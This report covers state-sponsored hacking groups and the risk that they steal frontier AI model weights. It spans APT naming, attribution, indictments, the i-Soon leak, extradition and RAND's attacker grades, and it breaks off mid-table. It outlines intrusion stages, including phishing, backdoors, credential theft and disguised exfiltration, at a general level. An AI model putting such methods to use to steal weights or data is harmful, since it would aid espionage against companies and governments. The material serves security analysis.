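# State hacking groups and the theft of frontier AI models for surveillance and military use

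## What APT groups are and what it means to steal an AI model

An advanced persistent threat (APT) group is a skilled hacking team, usually run or sponsored by a state, that breaks into chosen computer networks and stays hidden for months or years. Since the mid-2000s, such groups have copied blueprints, business plans and email from companies and governments. Intruders can also copy a large AI model, because most of what it can do is stored in a set of files called the model weights. As of late 2026, no company or government had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen the weights of a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. The evidence on whether states want to steal these weights, could do so or have already tried is therefore indirect.

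### The term and its three words

Greg Rattray, a US Air Force colonel, supplied the term "advanced persistent threat" (APT) as a code that officers could use in the open. Richard Bejtlich, a former Air Force intelligence officer, recalled in The Daily Swig's *Former military intelligence officer introduces idea of ‘network resident threats’* that they could not otherwise discuss Chinese intrusions into American networks without straying into classified matters. Recollections of when the term appeared differ by a year. Rattray dated it to 2007, in a message quoted by Bejtlich (2020) in *Greg Rattray Invented the Term Advanced Persistent Threat*. In a glossary published by SANS, a security training organisation, the writer remembered hearing it from the 8th Air Force at a small meeting in 2006.

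The term APT was in public use by 2009. In TaoSecurity's *What Is APT and What Does It Want?* (2010), Bejtlich counted 34 distinct search results for it in July 2009 and 169 the following January, when the US security firm Mandiant first published on the subject. The term was already in use when Mandiant's best-known report, *APT1* (2013), tied one group to a particular unit of the Chinese army.

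Bejtlich's 2010 post also defined each of the three words. "Advanced" means that the operators can use the whole range of intrusion methods and choose the one that suits the target, from a published attack on an old flaw to a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. The term does not mean that every attack is sophisticated. The Australian Signals Directorate (2024) reported, with agencies of seven other countries, that the Chinese group APT40 still succeeds with flaws dating from 2017. It also expected the group to turn newly published flaws into attacks within hours or days. In the Daily Swig interview, Bejtlich estimated that only a handful of countries can use the full range of methods, up to tampered hardware and attacks on satellites. He named the United States, Britain, Russia, China, Israel and perhaps France, and said that other state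 intruders can be "clumsy clowns".

"Persistent" means that the hackers have a mission and take orders, like any intelligence unit, and keep as much contact with the victim's network as the mission needs. Mandiant found that the group it called APT1 kept access to a victim's network for 356 days on average, and in one case for four years and ten months. The average covers the 91 of 141 victims for which the firm could tell when access ended. "Threat" refers to people with funding and a purpose, not malicious software spreading on its own.

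People disagree about whether hackers who steal money can count as APT groups. Bejtlich excluded groups that target cash. When a reader asked why, a Mandiant employee replied that thieves tend to leave once they have the money, while APT groups keep a stock of compromised machines for later use. Another reader objected that all three words describe organised criminals equally well, and several thought "APT" was a marketing term for espionage. The official US definition, in NIST's *advanced persistent threat*, mentions neither states nor money. It requires expertise, significant resources, repeated attempts over a long period and adaptation to the defender's resistance, and a rich criminal gang could meet those criteria. In practice, the security industry mostly keeps "APT" for state hackers, who may be officers, soldiers or contractors, and uses other labels for criminals who hack for money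 without a state's orders. North Korea's hackers steal money for the state, and companies still give them APT numbers.

### Many names for one group

APT40 has at least ten names. MITRE ATT&CK's *Leviathan* (2018), an entry in a public catalogue kept by the US non-profit MITRE, lists eight names besides Leviathan: APT40, MUDCARP, Kryptonite Panda, Gadolinium, Bronze Mohawk, TEMP.Jumper, TEMP.Periscope and Gingham Typhoon. In July 2026 Google, which had bought Mandiant, began replacing numbered names like APT40 with pairs of words, and APT40 became ISLAND CASTLE. Under the scheme, set out in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026), the second word is CASTLE for China, RELIC for Russia, NEPTUNE for North Korea, ION for Iran and COMET for criminals.

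Branding explains some of this, but most of it comes from how analysts work. They infer groups from incidents that look alike. At Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, analysts first collect incidents into an "activity cluster", then track a temporary group, and finally give it a lasting name. Another company has different customers, sees different incidents, and may draw the group's boundaries differently. For this reason, MITRE warns against reading the lists in ATT&CK as exact matches, and the eight countries' agencies wrote only that the activity they investigated "overlaps" with APT40 and its other names.

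Efforts to reconcile the different names for hacking groups have been modest. Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* presents a table, made with the security company CrowdStrike, that matches the two firms' names for the same groups. For instance, the Russian group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard is also known as Cozy Bear, APT29 or UNC2452. Microsoft says it has no plan for a single naming standard.

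### How attribution works, and how sure it is

Attribution means establishing who carried out an intrusion and for whom. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*, US government investigators start with the attackers' habits, their malicious software and what it did. They then look for the servers that controlled the software, and combine all this with analysis of who would have wanted to target that victim. Mandiant explains that a custom-built tool that has turned up nowhere else is strong evidence of who used it, though seldom enough alone, while a tool that anyone can download is almost no evidence.

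Investigators can link two intrusions to the same people more easily than they can show which country those people work in, and showing that a government gave the order is harder still. In the APT1 case, Mandiant watched the group log in to its own attack servers 1,905 times. In over 97% of these sessions, the operators used internet addresses registered in Shanghai and computers set to simplified Chinese. Two of the group's four home networks served Pudong, the district where the army's Unit 61398 has its headquarters. The unit recruited English speakers trained in network operations, and the group stole mainly from organisations in English-speaking countries. Mandiant concluded that APT1 was Unit 61398. The only alternative it could see was that a secret organisation of Chinese speakers was doing the same work, at the same scale, right next to the unit's headquarters.

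That is a strong circumstantial case, but it contains no order, payslip or confession. An intruder can fake a keyboard setting or rent an address, but is unlikely to do so this consistently for years. Mandiant itself said in 2010 that nobody could determine how far the Chinese government was involved. In January 2013, China's defence ministry called accusations of this kind groundless without conclusive evidence. Investigators have no standard method or common scale of confidence, so "linked to China" can mean very different things in two reports. Indictments and leaked files can make attribution more specific, because they sometimes name the people involved and their employers.

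### The course of a long intrusion

Mandiant describes the usual sequence. The hackers get in, most often through an email written to deceive a particular employee or a weakness in an internet-facing server, and install a backdoor so they can return. The first machine they reach rarely holds the data they want, so they collect passwords, map the network and move between computers, using real employees' accounts where they can. They also install more backdoors to keep their access if one is discovered. When they find the data, they pack it into password-protected archives and send it out in a form that resembles ordinary traffic. They then keep looking for more until the defenders have removed them entirely.

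An APT intrusion can be unspectacular, as one case published by the Australian Signals Directorate shows. In July 2022, APT40 entered an unnamed organisation's network through a custom web application. The group took login details and a large amount of sensitive data from the outer part of the network, but firewalls kept it from doing the same further in. The organisation learned of the intrusion in mid-August, when the agency called, and blocked the group's access in September.

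Hackers would use the same steps against an AI company. They would try to reach the storage that holds the model's weights, or the account of someone allowed to read it.

### Five countries

China's hacking groups have the largest public record. They include the army's Unit 61398 and APT40, which the eight countries' agencies tie to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. CISA (2025), the US cyber defence agency, warned with foreign partners that Chinese state hackers were seeking lasting access to critical infrastructure on several continents, in activity that overlaps with the group known as Salt Typhoon. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, FBI, NSA Flag China's Integrity Tech Cyber Threat* covers an October 2026 warning about a private firm that builds tools and hosts servers for such campaigns. The Slovak security company ESET (2026) recorded a cluster of activity against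 Taiwan's semiconductor industry between April and September 2026. *Chinese-speaking hackers spied on dozens of organizations in Russia and Belarus* (Antoniuk, 2026) relays findings by the Russian firm Kaspersky that the spying on these two partners of Beijing goes back to at least 2022. Kaspersky identified the hackers by language and did not name a government. The security firm Trellix detected 41.4% less activity from China-aligned groups in the six months to September 2026, but cautioned that the hackers may have become harder to see, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Nation-State Threat Activity Falls Sharply in Q2 and Q3 2026* (2026) reports. One of these groups, Weaver Ant, had been inside an Asian telephone company's network for more than four years before anyone noticed.

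Russia's groups currently support its war in Ukraine. ESET found them targeting governments, armed forces and defence companies in Europe, above all in Ukraine, and Belarus-aligned groups increasingly pursue the same ends. An analysis cited in ITPro's *Confused at all the threat group names?* links one long-running group, which Microsoft calls Secret Blizzard and CrowdStrike calls Venomous Bear, to Center 16 of the FSB, the Russian security service.

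North Korea's hackers spy and raise money. Bejtlich says they turned to banks and cryptocurrency exchanges because sanctions left the regime short of foreign currency. In mid-2026 ESET found that cryptocurrency companies and software developers were still among the main targets. The Lazarus group had also resumed approaching people in the drone industry with fake job offers, probably to help North Korea build its own drones.

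Iran's groups were less active for a time before April 2026. ESET thinks this was most likely because the regime's own internet restrictions hindered them. Two of the groups, MuddyWater and a branch of OilRig, then resumed operations, mostly against organisations in Israel but also against a few American companies.

The American entry in this record is the Equation Group, which Kaspersky described in 2015 and China lists as APT-C-40. Kaspersky traced the group's activity to at least 2001 and documented some 500 infections in at least 42 countries, with Iran and Russia among the main targets. Some of the group's software could rewrite the built-in code of hard disks and so survive a complete erasure. Kaspersky did not name the people behind it, but the software contained codewords of the US National Security Agency (NSA), and these and tools that leaked later point to the agency's hacking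 unit. In 2022 China's virus emergency centre and the security company Qihoo 360 accused that unit of taking more than 140 gigabytes from Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an. Their evidence resembled Mandiant's: American keyboard settings, tools that matched the leaked ones, and activity that kept to US working hours and stopped on US holidays. Anyone who accepts such evidence in the Shanghai case should also take it seriously in the NSA case.

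### Model weights

A large AI model works through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. The weights start out random. During training, a computer runs the model on enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusts each weight to improve the answers. What the model learns, such as chemistry or programming, is spread across the weights rather than stored in a separate database.

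Model files are large because they contain so many weights. At the common two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights fills two terabytes, and one with five trillion fills ten. Files of that size are hard to smuggle out, but the state hacking group APT1 took 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from a single organisation over ten months. At that average pace, two terabytes would take about three months. An AI company may watch its outgoing traffic more closely than that victim did, and a thief who sent more each day to finish sooner would risk being noticed.

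Running a trained model to get answers is called inference, and it costs far less than training. Finding the right numbers takes researchers' time, failed experiments and a training run that can occupy many thousands of specialised chips for months. Someone who already has the numbers needs software that applies them in the right order and enough chips to hold them in memory. Two terabytes would fit on a few dozen chips at most, though serving millions of users would take far more.

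The owner cannot recover stolen model weights, and the thief can duplicate them in minutes. The original files stay in place, so no missing files reveal the theft. A company can cancel a stolen password, but it cannot disable weights on someone else's machines or add safeguards to them (the refusals, filters and monitoring that developers use to prevent misuse). A stolen copy does become outdated, because it doesn't get the improvements in the developer's later models.

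A state that wants the abilities of an advanced model can get them in four ways:

- It can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to use. The state then runs the model on its own machines, where the developer cannot watch.
- It can use API access, which means sending questions over the internet to a model whose weights stay with the provider. The provider can monitor the traffic, refuse requests and cut off the account.
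- It can use distillation, in which engineers train their own model on the answers of another. This copies some of the abilities without taking the weights, and US agencies accused Chinese AI firms of doing it to American frontier models in September 2026, as ExecutiveGov notes.
- It can steal the weights. That yields the entire model, including one its developer has never released, with no provider in a position to see how the state uses it.

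## Court records and leaked files: who state hackers work for and why few are punished

In May 2014 US prosecutors indicted five Chinese army officers, the first people they had charged with hacking for a state. Many more indictments have followed, and in 2024 someone leaked a Chinese hacking company's internal files online. The indictments and leaked files include names, employers and prices. Nearly all the charges are untried, so the conduct they describe remains unproven.

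### Soldiers, front companies and contractors

The five officers belonged to Unit 61398, the army unit that Mandiant had identified as APT1 the year before. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, three of them broke into networks and the other two supported them, mainly by managing the internet domains used in the attacks. The victims were the steelworkers' union and five companies in nuclear power, metals and solar energy.

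The thefts closely tracked the business of Chinese state-owned companies. In 2010 the reactor maker Westinghouse was building four power plants in China and negotiating with one of these companies. During the talks, an officer named Sun Kailiang stole designs for the plants' pipes and emails from the executives in charge of the relationship. Another officer, Huang Zhenyu, did programming for a state-owned company on the unit's orders, including a "secret" database of intelligence on the iron and steel industries.

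China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) works through local branches, which often use companies as intermediaries with hackers. Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, charged in 2018 as members of APT10, worked for a company in Tianjin. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged* links them to the ministry's Tianjin bureau and reports that Zhu hacked and recruited others, while Zhang wrote and tested malware.

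From about 2014, APT10 attacked managed service providers, companies that run other organisations' computers. The hackers stole administrators' passwords from a provider and used them to enter its customers' networks. They moved the data they stole through other computers belonging to the provider or its customers before sending it out. The campaign had victims in at least 12 countries. Even an AI developer with a well-guarded network could be attacked the same way if an outside supplier holds passwords to that network.

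In the APT40 case, unsealed in July 2021, the company itself, Hainan Xiandun, was allegedly a front. Three officers of the MSS branch in Hainan province managed its hackers and linguists. The fourth defendant, Wu Shurong, worked there writing malicious software and supervising other hackers. A local university helped with the firm's payroll and benefits and gave it a mailing address, and staff at several universities helped find recruits, according to the Justice Department's *Four Chinese Nationals Working with the Ministry of State Security Charged*.

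Much of what APT40 stole would have let Chinese companies skip long and expensive research, for instance on submersibles, autonomous vehicles and specialty chemicals. Stealing model weights would save research costs in a similar way. APT40 also made some of its outgoing data look like an employee's ordinary use of Dropbox, the file-storage service.

### i-Soon and the market for stolen data

Private contractors have more freedom to choose their victims. The best documented is Anxun Information Technology, known as i-Soon. In February 2024 an unknown person posted hundreds of its documents on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to Nextgov's *US charges 12 Chinese nationals for hacks into government systems* (2025), they showed the company working hard to break into foreign governments' systems at Beijing's direction. Two employees confirmed to the Associated Press that the files came from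 i-Soon and that the company and the police were investigating the leak.

The files contain contracts, sales brochures and staff chats. Analysts at the security company SentinelOne found that data from Vietnam's economy ministry sold for about $55,000, and data from other ministries for less. The employees who did the hacking complained about low pay in their chats. The brochures are weaker evidence than the contracts and the complaints, because sales material can exaggerate what a company can do.

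A year later US prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees, including the chief executive, and two officers of the Ministry of Public Security, China's national police. The Justice Department (2025) put the company's revenue in the tens of millions of dollars. i-Soon billed roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. It sold or tried to sell data to at least 43 bureaus of the police and the MSS, in at least 31 provinces and municipalities, and it taught police employees to hack for themselves. Its targets included the foreign ministries of Taiwan, India, South Korea and Indonesia, as well as religious organisations and newspapers critical of Beijing.

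i-Soon took orders, but it also hacked on its own initiative and looked for a buyer afterwards. Two further defendants, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai of the group APT27, worked mainly in this second way. Yin stole data and Zhou sold some of it through i-Soon. Only some of their customers had links to the Chinese government or army. The Justice Department says that contractors of this type break into far more computers than the state has any use for, and sell what it does not want to others.

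Brett Leatherman, who heads the FBI's cyber division, said in April 2026 that the arrangement gives the government "a form of plausible deniability" but has also "gotten out of control" (AsiaOne, *Chinese hackers vulnerable to US arrest if they travel, FBI official says*). The arrangement also makes it harder to establish who stole something. A contractor who got hold of model weights might offer them to several buyers, and the government might learn of the theft only from the contractor's offer.

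### What protects a state hacker

State hackers benefit from several separate legal rules, each with gaps. No single rule gives them the immunity people often say they have.

Hacking on a government's orders is generally lawful in that government's own country. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the statute behind most of these indictments, exempts lawfully authorised intelligence work by American agencies. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 lets the country's intelligence agencies use the means they need, inside China and abroad. An American or Chinese intelligence officer can therefore break the other country's law while obeying their own. Contractors who hack without orders, hoping to sell what they steal, have less protection. Chinese criminal law forbids unauthorised intrusion, so they rely on officials choosing not to enforce it.

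A hacking victim who sues the foreign government responsible will probably lose. Under the US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, American courts cannot hear a case against a foreign state unless one of the act's exceptions applies. One exception covers injuries that a state causes in the United States. In *Kidane v. Ethiopia*, an American citizen living in Maryland, who sued as Kidane, accused Ethiopia of infecting his home computer with spyware and recording his calls. In 2017 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the exception applies only if the whole wrongful act takes place in the United States, and that this one had begun abroad, where someone had planned the operation and sent the infected email. By that logic, a foreign government that hacks from its own territory is safe from this kind of suit.

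The act also has an exception for commercial activity, which a company might invoke if a state stole its secrets to help a business. But in 2020 another federal appeals court refused to treat alleged hacking by Qatar as commercial. Private companies that work for states have less protection from lawsuits. The same court ruled in 2021 that NSO Group, an Israeli spyware maker, could not claim a foreign state's immunity for work done for government customers, and a court could rule the same way on a firm like i-Soon.

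In practice, state hackers' most important protection is that their own countries won't extradite them. China's extradition law bars the government from handing over Chinese citizens, and Article 61 of the Russian constitution does the same for Russians. Neither country has an extradition treaty with the United States. Some democracies also refuse to extradite their own citizens but can try them at home. China and Russia could do the same, but they have little reason to try an officer for following orders.

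International law contains no general ban on spying in peacetime. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of how existing law applies to cyber operations, concludes that espionage is not unlawful in itself, although the way a state carries it out may be. Its experts could not agree whether copying data from a computer in another country violates that country's sovereignty if nothing breaks. Governments disagree as well. France has said that a state's intrusion into French systems can breach French sovereignty, while Britain has denied that sovereignty creates a separate rule against such intrusions.

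The United States has tried to distinguish spying for national security from stealing to help companies. In September 2015, President Barack Obama and President Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The agreement was a political promise, not a treaty. The distinction is also hard to apply to AI models, because an intelligence agency and a software company could use the same weights.

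International law does not protect an indicted officer everywhere. It gives officials some immunity in foreign courts for acts they carry out for the state, and gives accredited diplomats much more. But countries have long tried captured foreign spies, and an army officer or contractor on holiday has no diplomatic status. Announcing the APT10 charges in 2018, US Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein warned that a foreign state's protection gives hackers "no free pass", according to the Justice Department. That is true in law, but an American court still needs another country to make the arrest.

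### The arrest of Xu Zewei

Police in Milan arrested Xu Zewei, a Chinese citizen then aged 33, on 3 July 2025 at the US Justice Department's request. Xu was on holiday with his wife, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

US prosecutors say Xu hacked for the MSS's Shanghai bureau while employed by a company called Shanghai Powerock Network. According to the Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*, Xu confirmed to an MSS officer on about 19 February 2020 that he had broken into the network of a university in southern Texas. Three days later, the officer allegedly told him to target the mailboxes of particular COVID-19 researchers there. Xu allegedly reported later that he had the contents.

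The indictment also ties Xu to Hafnium, a campaign in 2020 and 2021 that exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, which is widely used email server software. The FBI says the group behind it compromised more than 12,700 American organisations. At one law firm, Xu and others allegedly searched the stolen mail for terms such as "Chinese sources" and "MSS". These terms suggest they wanted to find out what Americans knew about Chinese intelligence, which is a normal concern for any spy service.

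Xu fought extradition for nine months. An Italian court ruled in April 2026 that Italy could extradite him to the United States, and Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's government then decided to do so, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *Italy Decides to Extradite Chinese Man US Wants for Hacking* (Bloomberg, 2026). China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "fabricating charges through political manipulation" and urged Italy not to become an accomplice, AsiaOne reports.

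Xu was extradited on 25 April and pleaded not guilty two days later in Houston, where he was held in a federal detention centre. He says that the Italian police caught the wrong man (Cluley, 2026, *Alleged Silk Typhoon hacker extradited to the United States to face charges*). The court set a detention hearing for 30 April, according to the Justice Department. No jury had yet heard the evidence. The most serious of the nine counts carry up to 20 years in prison each. Xu's co-defendant, Zhang Yu, remained at large.

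Xu's extradition from Milan to Houston required an arrest, a favourable court ruling and a political decision by a government willing to anger Beijing. A government that wanted better relations with China could have refused at the last step. His case shows that a contractor can end up in an American court, but it is little evidence of how likely that is for an officer who stays in China.

### Criminal hackers and the people in between

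Criminal hackers without state backing face the same American laws but have far fewer places to hide. Law360's *Canadian Man Cops To Extensive Hacking, Extortion Scheme* reports that a Canadian pleaded guilty in an American court to working with others to break into the networks of more than 165 organisations and threatening to publish their data unless they paid. Canada routinely extradites people to the United States.

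Chinese nationality does not protect a suspect found in a country that cooperates with the United States. In October 2026 the Netherlands extradited Zheng Zhao, a Chinese citizen accused of taking part in a cryptocurrency fraud run from Cambodia, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Extradited for Alleged Role in Multimillion-Dollar Cryptocurrency Scam* (2026). Zhao was charged with fraud rather than hacking, but like Xu he was extradited from a third country.

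A Russian case shows how location can affect whether hackers charged in the same indictment are punished. In 2017 US prosecutors charged two FSB officers and two hackers the officers had allegedly used to break into Yahoo. One hacker, Karim Baratov, lived in Canada, where police arrested him within weeks. A US judge sentenced him to five years in prison. The other, Alexsey Belan, was in Russia and stayed free. Prosecutors said Belan had also used the access to make money while working for the FSB, for example by searching Yahoo accounts for gift card numbers.

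Russia tolerates many hacking gangs that have no spying duties, as long as they leave Russian victims alone. The government can reverse this choice. In January 2022 the FSB detained 14 suspected members of REvil, a gang that locked victims' files and demanded ransoms, and said it had acted on an American request. Cooperation between the two countries largely collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine the following month.

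Some Chinese contractors have had a similar understanding with the authorities. In 2020 US prosecutors charged three men from Chengdu 404, a company in Sichuan province, with intrusions by the group APT41. The targets ranged from foreign governments to video game companies, whose virtual goods could be sold for cash. One of the men allegedly told an associate that he was close to the MSS and would be safe unless something very big happened. The two agreed to stop hacking targets inside China.

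North Korean hackers steal as part of their official duties. In 2021 prosecutors charged three programmers from the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the country's military intelligence agency, with trying to steal and extort more than $1.3 billion. The FBI later blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. The United States and UN investigators say that North Korea uses such stolen money to help pay for weapons. The state also shelters the hackers, so their legal position is closer to a Chinese officer's than to a private criminal's.

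Governments can sometimes free imprisoned hackers through prisoner exchanges. Russia recovered two men in the large August 2024 exchange that freed the American journalist Evan Gershkovich and others: Roman Seleznev, who was serving 27 years for credit card theft, and Vladislav Klyushin, whose associates had hacked companies' unpublished financial results to trade on them. In a smaller exchange that November, China got back Xu Yanjun, an MSS officer convicted of economic espionage. He was the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial, and he served about six years of a 20-year sentence, counting from his arrest in Belgium.

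China has used this method in other disputes. Broadband Breakfast's *China's Huawei Technologies Faces Racketeering Trial in New York* (2026) recounts a 2021 deal in which the United States dropped its extradition request for Meng Wanzhou, a Huawei executive accused of fraud, and two Canadians held in China were freed. Xu Zewei could become valuable in a similar exchange if a court convicts him.

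The government that protects a hacker can also fall. In October 2026, almost two years after President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in Syria, a US court sentenced Ahmad Umar Agha, a member of the Syrian Electronic Army, to 42 months in prison. The group had supported Assad and hijacked the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013, according to *Syrian Hacker Gets Prison Time in US After Over a Decade* (Kovacs, 2026).

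### Whether charges and sanctions deter

American officials rarely expect an indictment to bring a Chinese officer to court soon, and they usually combine it with other measures. In the March 2025 cases, the Justice Department seized servers and internet domains, and the State Department offered rewards of up to $10 million for information on the i-Soon defendants and up to $2 million each for Yin and Zhou. The Treasury imposed sanctions on Yin, Zhou and Zhou's company that freeze any property they have under American jurisdiction and forbid Americans to deal with them. The Treasury also sanctioned two of the seven people charged in the APT31 case, according to the Justice Department's *Seven Hackers Associated with Chinese Government Charged with Computer Intrusions*.

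The best evidence that such pressure works comes from 2014 to 2016. The indictment of the five army officers was part of an American effort to set a norm against commercial espionage, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Indictment of PLA officers* explains. Sixteen months later, Xi made the promise to Obama. The security firm FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, reported in 2016 that successful break-ins by the China-based groups it tracked had fallen sharply since mid-2014.

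The decline is hard to credit to the indictment alone. Xi was reorganising the army and fighting corruption in it during the same years, and both efforts could have curbed officers who hacked for companies on the side. Some groups may also have become better at hiding. China immediately responded to the indictment by summoning the US ambassador and suspending cooperation on cyber issues (Tandon, 2014, *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China*).

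Later cases are less encouraging. APT10's alleged campaign continued into 2018, more than two years after Xi's promise. APT40 kept working after the United States named three of its managers in charges. A year later, in July 2022, it broke into the network described by the Australian Signals Directorate.

Criminal charges may deter individuals more easily than governments. AsiaOne quotes Leatherman as saying that protection inside China "does not extend the moment you cross a border." A young programmer who hopes to travel, study abroad or work for a foreign company has something to lose by joining a firm like Powerock. Nobody has published a good count of people who turned down such work, and if there were only a few, the Chinese state could replace them. Charges probably raise the price of hiring skilled hackers and force groups to rebuild their servers, but there is little sign that they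 would make a government give up a target it badly wanted.

China has also begun to accuse individual foreign hackers publicly. In April 2025, police in the city of Harbin put three people on a wanted list and accused them of attacking the computer systems of the Asian Winter Games on behalf of the US National Security Agency. China is unlikely to put them on trial, just as the United States is unlikely to try the officers of Unit 61398, unless the accused travel to a country willing to hand them over.

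### What the two governments admit

President Donald Trump has said publicly that the United States does what it accuses China of doing. NDTV's *We Spy Like Hell On Them* (2026) reports that on the flight home from Beijing in May 2026, he told reporters that Xi had raised American attacks on China during their talks. Trump added, "what they do, we do too". On 19 November, he told Fox News in Shenzhen, "We spy on China, they spy on us." He thought American spies were better but gave no evidence or details, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Says 'We Spy on China, They Spy on Us'*. In December, some coverage, including Gulf News' *AI-powered cyberattacks suspected in breaches of CIA, FBI, and Agriculture systems*, set this remark beside new reports of Chinese intrusions into US agencies, but Trump had made it about two weeks before those reports appeared.

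China has made no comparable admission. In response to the December reports, its embassy in Washington said that China "consistently opposes and cracks down on hacking activities", according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. Mint's *China's HARDCORE Response To Trump's 'Spy' Allegations On Beijing* reports that Chinese officials have also called the United States the world's biggest "hacking empire". Trump's words support that accusation in general terms but confirm no particular operation. The Chinese denials are equally general and do not explain the contracts and chats in the i-Soon files.

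### Charges that no court has tested

A US indictment comes from a grand jury, a panel of citizens who normally hear only the prosecutors' side and need to find only probable cause, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. If defendants never come to court, they don't get to challenge the evidence, and the government does not have to show how it learned what an officer in Shanghai wrote to a contractor. The Justice Department cautions that every fact it describes in the APT10 case is an allegation.

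A few cases have ended in convictions. Su Bin, a Chinese businessman arrested in Canada, pleaded guilty in 2016 to conspiring with hackers in China to steal data on American military aircraft, and received almost four years in prison. A jury convicted Xu Yanjun in 2021. These convictions make the general account of state-directed theft more credible, but they don't prove the charges against other people.

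Court records are also a poor guide to which country hacks most. Prosecutors choose cases they can describe without exposing their sources, and they do not charge American officers for authorised operations abroad. The i-Soon leak avoids some of this bias because it came from inside the industry, though it covers only one company.

The material stolen in these hacking cases includes pipe designs, vaccine research and a lot of email, but no frontier model weights. The best-known American prosecution over AI secrets was of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who copied files while he worked there.

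## Expert assessments: what states can do that criminals cannot, and whether AI companies could stop them

Court records show only what state hackers have already stolen. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, is the most detailed public attempt to estimate what they could steal if a government made one company its top target. It sorts attackers into five grades, estimates how likely each grade is to succeed with 38 methods of attack, and describes the defences a company would need against each grade.

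RAND's estimates are expert judgements, not counts of attacks. It interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six government security specialists, six prominent figures from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers and two specialists in insider threats. RAND included an attack method if it could find a documented case of its use, or if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely. It also included a few methods that several experts said states had used in cases not yet public.

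### Five grades of attacker

RAND grades operations rather than organisations, on a scale of operational capacity (OC) from 1 to 5. Operations at each level can do everything that those at lower levels can.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional skill | Days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure |
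| OC3: criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
| OC4: standard operations by leading state services | 100 people, including spies and specialists in physical break-ins | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and access to communications networks |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The same state resources, with access built up over decades |

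OC3 also includes insiders such as a disgruntled senior researcher. An insider has far less money and hacking skill than a criminal syndicate but already has access to sensitive systems. RAND groups the two together because defending against either costs about the same.

Working for a state does not by itself put a hacker in OC4. The Chinese contractor i-Soon charged enough for a single inbox to use up the whole budget of an OC2 operation, but its price was far below the ceiling for OC3. RAND places many of the leading state-sponsored groups in OC4 and estimates that the top countries can each run more than 100 such operations a year. OC5 covers only the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. A state's ability to steal a particular model therefore depends partly on how much its leaders want it.

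The grades do not mention specific countries, and they describe American agencies as well as Chinese ones. RAND's best figure for the number of operations comes from the United States, whose spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, according to documents that The Washington Post reported in 2013. That fits the estimate of more than 100 a year, although the figure does not measure how large each operation was.

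RAND's other figures on staff and money give a sense of scale, but they are old and of uneven quality:

- **United States.** RAND gives the Defense Department's 2020 budget as at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations and $2.6 billion for training. Its source is a March 2019 article about a budget request, so the department may have spent a different amount. A hundred OC4 operations at the maximum of $10 million each would cost $1 billion.
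- **China.** RAND credits the country with more than 175,000 hackers, a number that FBI Director Christopher Wray "implied" to Congress in April 2023. Wray actually gave a ratio, at least 50 Chinese hackers for every member of the FBI's cyber staff. The total depends on whom one counts on each side, and Wray was asking for a larger budget at the time.
- **North Korea.** The country allegedly spent 10% to 20% of its military budget on cyber operations, or about $400 million to $800 million. The figure comes from a 2015 BBC interview with a defector and predates the regime's largest cryptocurrency thefts.

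If the estimate for North Korea is roughly right, one OC5 operation at the top of the range would cost more than the country's hackers received in a year. The money stolen from Bybit, a theft the FBI blames on them, could cover that cost, but money alone would not quickly provide the expertise and access that other states have spent decades building.

### Which methods separate states from criminals

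RAND scored each attack method from 1 to 5 by its chance of success for each grade of attacker. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. The score applies to one operation against an average technology company with ordinary security, and it also reflects whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remain.

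The 38 methods fall into nine categories. Four are conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing employees' credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it, for instance by finding a forgotten copy of the weights. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with the software used to train models. The other four are unusual routes to data or networks, such as wiretaps; physical access; attacks through suppliers; and human agents.

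When RAND announced the study, it illustrated the gap with flaws in the software that runs AI models. An amateur has less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting one, while a top-priority state operation has more than an 80% chance. But criminal syndicates score 4 for the same method, which means a 60% to 80% chance. A selection of RAND's scores shows larger differences between states and criminals for other methods.

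| Method | Criminals and insiders (OC3) | Standard state operation (OC4) | Top-priority state operation (OC5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving employees | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a single zero-day | 4 | 5 | 5 |
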